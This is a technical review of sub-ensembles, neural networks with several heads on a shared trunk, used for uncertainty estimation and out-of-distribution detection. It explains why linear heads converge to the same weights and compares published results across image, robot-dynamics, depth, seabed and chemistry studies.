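Hofman and colleagues scored images by how much the heads disagree, whereas Valdenegro-Toro used predictive entropy, which can separate images well even when all the heads agree. The single network in the benchmark has no members to disagree, so its 0.872 must come from another score, presumably one based on its predicted probabilities. The sub-ensemble's selective prediction result on CIFAR-10 suggests that it might have come close to that figure if scored by predictive entropy, but Hofman and colleagues did not report this.

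The heads also differed in size. Even the smallest head in Valdenegro-Toro's SVHN network had two fully connected layers, with rectified linear units between them. Wherever he split the network, he therefore copied more of it than the benchmark did, which gave the heads more ways to differ from one another.

Valdenegro-Toro's entropy results suggest that the heads made different predictions. On unfamiliar images, average entropy was more than four times as high with five heads as with one. Averaging identical predictions leaves entropy unchanged, so the increase must have come from disagreement between the heads or from later heads that were less confident than the first. Lower confidence alone is an unlikely explanation, because entropy on familiar images fell slightly over the same range.

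The data also differed, but this probably matters less. The benchmark's figure of 0.502 is for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 much more than SVHN does. But Hofman and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on SVHN, reversing the 2019 pairing, and the sub-ensemble again scored 0.502, so the difficulty of telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 doesn't explain the result.

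One-layer heads do not always fail in this way. In probly's *Ensemble vs SubEnsemble Notebook*, a tutorial for the same software, a small network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST was then tested on pictures of clothing. With fifteen one-layer heads, the mean disagreement was 0.0060 on digits and 0.0373 on clothing, a sixfold increase. With six full networks, it rose from 0.0275 to 0.1259, less than fivefold. The tutorial does not give an AUROC. Each head trained for only one epoch, so the heads may have differed partly because they were far from converging. On an ordinary processor, each new head took about 4 seconds to train and each full network about 9.

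Some evidence also suggests that larger heads do better. Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, tested networks that label every pixel of an image and estimate its distance. Each of the sub-ensemble's ten heads was a complete decoder, the part of the network that turns features into a full-size output. They called a pixel uncertain if the predictive entropy of its label was above the image's average. In street scenes, the sub-ensemble marked 70% of the mislabelled pixels as uncertain, compared with 61% for the deep ensemble and 59% for MC-Dropout at the lower of two dropout rates. In indoor scenes, the three were within three percentage points of one another, with MC-Dropout slightly ahead.

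## Why do heads on a shared trunk tend to agree, and what have others done with the idea?

The heads of a sub-ensemble can agree on images for which the prediction should be uncertain, for two reasons. The trunk may discard whatever makes an image unusual, so no head can recover it. If each head is a single linear layer, training can also bring all the heads to the same weights, even if their starting weights differ. Larger heads help with both problems, but several later versions of the idea copy only the last layer.

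### Information the trunk discards

Each head receives only the trunk's features. Suppose the trunk of a digit classifier turns a photograph of a cat, x, into exactly the same features as some handwritten 3, x′. Then T(x) = T(x′), so K_i(T(x)) = K_i(T(x′)) for every head i. The heads therefore disagree about the cat exactly as much as they disagree about the 3. Neither disagreement nor predictive entropy can separate the two images, however many heads there are.

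Exact matches are unlikely, but near matches have much the same effect, because a head usually gives similar outputs for similar features. Ordinary training does little to prevent near matches, because it adjusts the trunk to tell the ten digits apart, and what distinguishes cats from digits may not matter for that. In a deep ensemble, each network has its own trunk, so one may mistake the cat for a 3 while another mistakes it for a 7.

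### Why linear heads end up the same

With a frozen trunk, the features z = T(x) of each training image are constants. A linear head multiplies them by a weight matrix W to get one score per class, s = Wz, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For an image whose correct class is y, the usual training loss is

ℓ(W) = −s_y + ln Σ_c exp(s_c).

The first term is linear in W, and the second is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. Their sum over the training images is therefore convex too, so training cannot get stuck at a low point that is worse than the best one. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point.

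Random starting weights and a different order of images change the route to that point, but training still ends there. Ten linear heads trained to convergence on the same features with the same weight decay therefore end up identical, and they agree on every image, including unfamiliar ones.

In practice the heads differ slightly because training stops before they get there. Without weight decay, they can also keep some of their initial differences, because each training step changes W only along combinations of the training images' features. An unfamiliar image with features outside those combinations would get different scores from different heads, which is what a detector needs. Weight decay gradually removes the initial differences.

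This explanation fits the chance-level result for one-layer heads on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. The trunk evidently preserved the difference between the images, since a single network separated the same images well.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* attributes the heads' agreement to shared gradients and measures how similar their weights become. On a scale where 0 means the heads' weights all lie along one line and 1 means they are at right angles, ordinary last-layer heads scored 0.037. A penalty on similar weights raised this to 0.981 but made the predictions only somewhat more varied. Diversifying the predictions directly worked better. The resulting ensemble fell between the weight-penalty version and a deep ensemble in both calibration and the spread of its predictions, and it still ran the trunk only once.

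*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes repulsive last-layer ensembles, which also act on predictions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* explains that one part of each training update pulls a head towards fitting the data and another pushes it away from heads with similar predictions. Identical heads are then no longer the best solution, so the convexity argument does not apply. The method also works on a pretrained network with a frozen trunk, so it is closely related to sub-ensembles.

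The other way to make the heads differ is to give each one a hidden layer. The loss is then no longer convex, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions, though those differences may not be useful. Every head in Valdenegro-Toro's 2019 experiments had at least one hidden layer. Splitting the network earlier also gives the heads features that retain more information about the input. Both are good reasons to copy more than the last layer if the extra computation is acceptable.

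### A test on a robot model

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of sharing a trunk in a model that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. The model serves as a simulator for training the robot's controller. It has five heads on one trunk, so each member shares about 89% of its weights with the others. Training penalises the controller for entering states on which the heads disagree.

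Singh trained three copies of this design and compared them with an ensemble of five complete models, each trained from a different random start. The table shows the average error divided by the spread of the members' predictions, and the share of true values within one standard deviation of the average prediction. Well-calibrated predictions with normally distributed errors would have a ratio of 0.80 and a share of 68%. Each row covers all steps up to that point, and 100 steps last two seconds.

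| Steps | Error ÷ spread, shared trunk | Error ÷ spread, independent | Within one standard deviation, shared trunk | Within one standard deviation, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 368 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 6.3% | 15.0% |

At 100 steps, using independent models halved the ratio. Singh attributes 71% of that improvement to a larger spread and the rest to more accurate predictions. At a single step, all of the improvement came from the spread, since the independent models' errors were very slightly larger. Even the independent models' spread was still much too small.

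The evidence is narrow because it comes from one robot with one gait, and the table is based on four trajectories from two recordings, too few for any comparison to be statistically significant in Singh's exact tests. A repeat with 20 trajectories and three independent models instead of five gave a similar improvement of 1.8 times. The five independent models also had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared-trunk ensemble and were trained on the data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the test could not reliably detect the remaining gain.

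The robot model's heads also trained together with their trunk, not on a frozen one, and they predict quantities such as joint positions, not classes. So the experiment supports the general idea that a shared trunk reduces disagreement, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a sub-ensemble of image classifiers.

Even when heads disagree too little, their disagreement can still rank predictions correctly by error. In the model's published version, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, although that version may have been trained on the same recordings. Out-of-distribution detection needs only a correct ranking, so too little disagreement matters less there than when someone reads it as a margin of error.

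### Earlier networks with shared layers

The idea of sharing early layers dates back to at least 2015, four years before Deep Sub-Ensembles. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) introduced TreeNets, image classifiers that branch from common early layers, and found that this sharing could improve an ensemble's performance. They also trained whole ensembles under a single loss that encouraged the members to differ, which greatly raised "oracle" accuracy, where a prediction counts as correct if any member is right. Oracle accuracy is useful when something else can choose between the members' answers, but improving it is a different goal from estimating uncertainty.

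Bootstrapped DQN applied the same structure to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its heads branch from shared convolutional layers, and each estimates how much reward every possible action will bring. The program follows one randomly chosen head for a whole episode, such as one game, so disagreement between the heads leads it to explore different strategies.

Valdenegro-Toro's 2019 paper cites Bootstrapped DQN but not TreeNets. It says Bootstrapped DQN differs in giving each head a different sample of the data. Training every head on all the data was a sensible choice, but not a new one. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) had already tried it and found it surprisingly effective, and *Shared Learning* (2017) likewise describes independent starting weights as more important than different samples.

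Unlike these two predecessors, Deep Sub-Ensembles freezes the trunk before training the other heads, and measures how the position of the cut affects uncertainty as well as error and computation. Freezing lets anyone with a trained network add heads without changing it. It also makes the convexity argument exact when the heads are linear.

### Depth estimation

Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, added sub-ensembles to Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a photograph. They attached ten new heads and trained them in rotation, one per batch of images. Each head therefore trained on only about a tenth of the batches, which gave the heads another way to differ. The rotation also kept training time only 5% to 10% above that of an ordinary single-headed model.

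Their timings help fill a gap left by the 2019 paper. With the smallest of three networks, the sub-ensemble needed 2.7 times the FLOPs of a single model and took 2.8 times as long, at 36.5 milliseconds per image against 12.9. With the largest, it needed 3.0 times the FLOPs but took 2.3 times as long. MC-Dropout with ten passes took about ten times as long as a single model in each case. On this hardware, FLOPs were a reasonable guide to actual running time.

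The uncertainty estimates were less impressive. Landgraf and colleagues flagged the more uncertain half of each image's pixels and counted how many of the badly wrong distances fell in that half. Random flagging would catch 50%. These are the results for the smallest network:

| Images | Sub-ensemble | MC-Dropout | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 70.4% | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| Street scenes | 65.4% | 52.5% | 70.6% |
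| Aerial photographs | 46.7% | 67.2% | 23.7% |

"Learned variance" is a single network with a second output for the expected size of its own error. It runs as fast as the ordinary model and was usually the best method on three of the four datasets, so Landgraf and colleagues favour it. One of those three had synthetic training images and real test images, so the method also worked on test images that did not closely resemble the training data. It failed badly on aerial photographs, which they attribute to the effect of large distances on its loss. A sub-ensemble therefore has to compete with methods that need less computation, as well as those that need more. They did not include a full deep ensemble, so the study does not show how much the sub-ensemble lost by sharing a trunk.

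### A hundred heads for seabed photographs

Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery*, used a committee of 100 linear heads on one trunk to find seabed photographs that a marine scientist should check by hand. On a difficult set of 500 test images, the committee was 78.6% accurate, compared with 79.4% for MC-Dropout with 100 passes and 79.0% for a single network. As they rejected more of the least confident predictions, the committee's accuracy on the rest nearly matched MC-Dropout's until about 65% of the images remained, and then levelled off.

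This is a large saving over 100 passes, but it doesn't show that 100 heads are better than one. The rejection test uses the highest averaged probability. A single network also provides a highest probability, but the comparison leaves it out. The abstract also describes performance as nearly identical to that of deep ensembles, but the comparisons are with MC-Dropout and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over weights.

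The reported NLL values cannot all be standard ones either. One version has 78.8% accuracy and a reported NLL of 0.145. When an image is misclassified, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the penalty is at least 0.693. The 21.2% of images that are misclassified would therefore bring the average to at least 0.147 on their own.

Gillis and colleagues argue that random starting weights give the heads enough variety. Their evidence is mostly that the trained weights differ, but the experiment with the weight penalty showed that differences in weights are a poor guide to differences in predictions. One of their own checks also showed no measurable benefit from variety among the heads on MNIST, an easy dataset. They started ten heads from identical weights, so that the heads stayed identical throughout training. Accuracy was 99.1%, the same as with random starting weights, and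 NLL was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for random starting weights.

### Shallow ensembles in chemistry

Researchers who simulate atoms and molecules use a similar design under another name. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, describe "shallow ensembles", which vary only the last layer of a network and share the rest. They cite a version by Kellner and Ceriotti that avoids the collapse of linear heads by training them jointly. Its loss resembles the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, with the heads' average ȳ as the mean and their variance σ² as the variance:

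½ [(y − ȳ)² / σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π].

If the heads agreed perfectly while their average was wrong, σ² would be zero and the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes the heads to disagree by about as much as they are typically wrong. Their disagreement is partly a learned estimate of error on the training data. That estimate is useful but may not be accurate for unfamiliar materials.

Several heads also make it easy to carry uncertainty through a later calculation, by repeating the calculation with each head's prediction and looking at the spread of the results. Kellner and Ceriotti used their ensemble to study how uncertainty about the energy of water grows with the number of molecules. They found that one component of the uncertainty grew roughly in proportion to the number of molecules and another with its square root.

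### Adoption and use as a baseline

Sub-ensembles are in use but have not become a standard baseline. The probly and untangle libraries include them, while torch-uncertainty and lightning-uq-box do not. Some recent papers on ensembles that need less compute also leave them out. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) discusses MC-Dropout, BatchEnsemble, Packed-Ensembles and several other methods as lighter alternatives to deep ensembles, but not sub-ensembles. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble only with a single network, MC-Dropout and deep ensembles. Two papers are a small sample, however, and both the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues and the depth study did test sub-ensembles.

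The study by Zamyatin and colleagues is still relevant, because BatchEnsemble also shares most of its weights between members. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and used SVHN as the unfamiliar images:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Divergence, CIFAR-10 | Divergence, SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.237 | – | – | 0.893 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.936 | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
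| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |

Divergence measures how much the members' predictions differ. BatchEnsemble's members barely differed, and its other scores were close to those of the single network. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, its members also had nearly identical weights. Zamyatin and colleagues conclude that it behaves more like one model than an ensemble, but they used a smaller network and shorter training than BatchEnsemble's original paper, which reported better results.

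BatchEnsemble is only partly comparable to sub-ensembles, however. Its divergence was tiny but still about five times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, BatchEnsemble detected unfamiliar images far better than one-layer heads did. Nearly identical members can therefore still help detect unfamiliar images, provided they disagree more on those images than on familiar ones.
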